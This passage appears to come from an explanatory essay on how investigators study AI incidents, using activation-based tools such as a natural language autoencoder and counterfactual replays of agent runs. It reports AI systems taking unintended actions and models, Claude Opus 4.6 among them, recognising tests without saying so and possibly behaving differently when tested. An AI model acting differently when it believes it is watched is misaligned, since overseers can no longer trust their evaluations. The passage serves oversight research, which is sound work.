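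People usually become involved after something has gone wrong. AISI refers to recent incidents, one of them during its own testing, in which AI systems did not behave as intended. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists investigations of such behaviour, including an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Lindsey writes that such inquiries often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which circumstances drove its decision. To study what a model was "thinking", investigators can compare its written reasoning with its activations, for instance with a natural language autoencoder.

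The method of Johnson's simulated fighter pilot from 1994, which replayed its decisions with one detail changed, suits the second question. An investigator can remove a sentence from a software agent's instructions and rerun the agent from the saved point. But the pilot had only ever flown in a simulator, while a software agent may have used a real website that has since changed, and the investigator then has to build an imitation of it. If the agent recognises the imitation as a test, it may behave differently than it did in the incident. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised tests without writing that it had.
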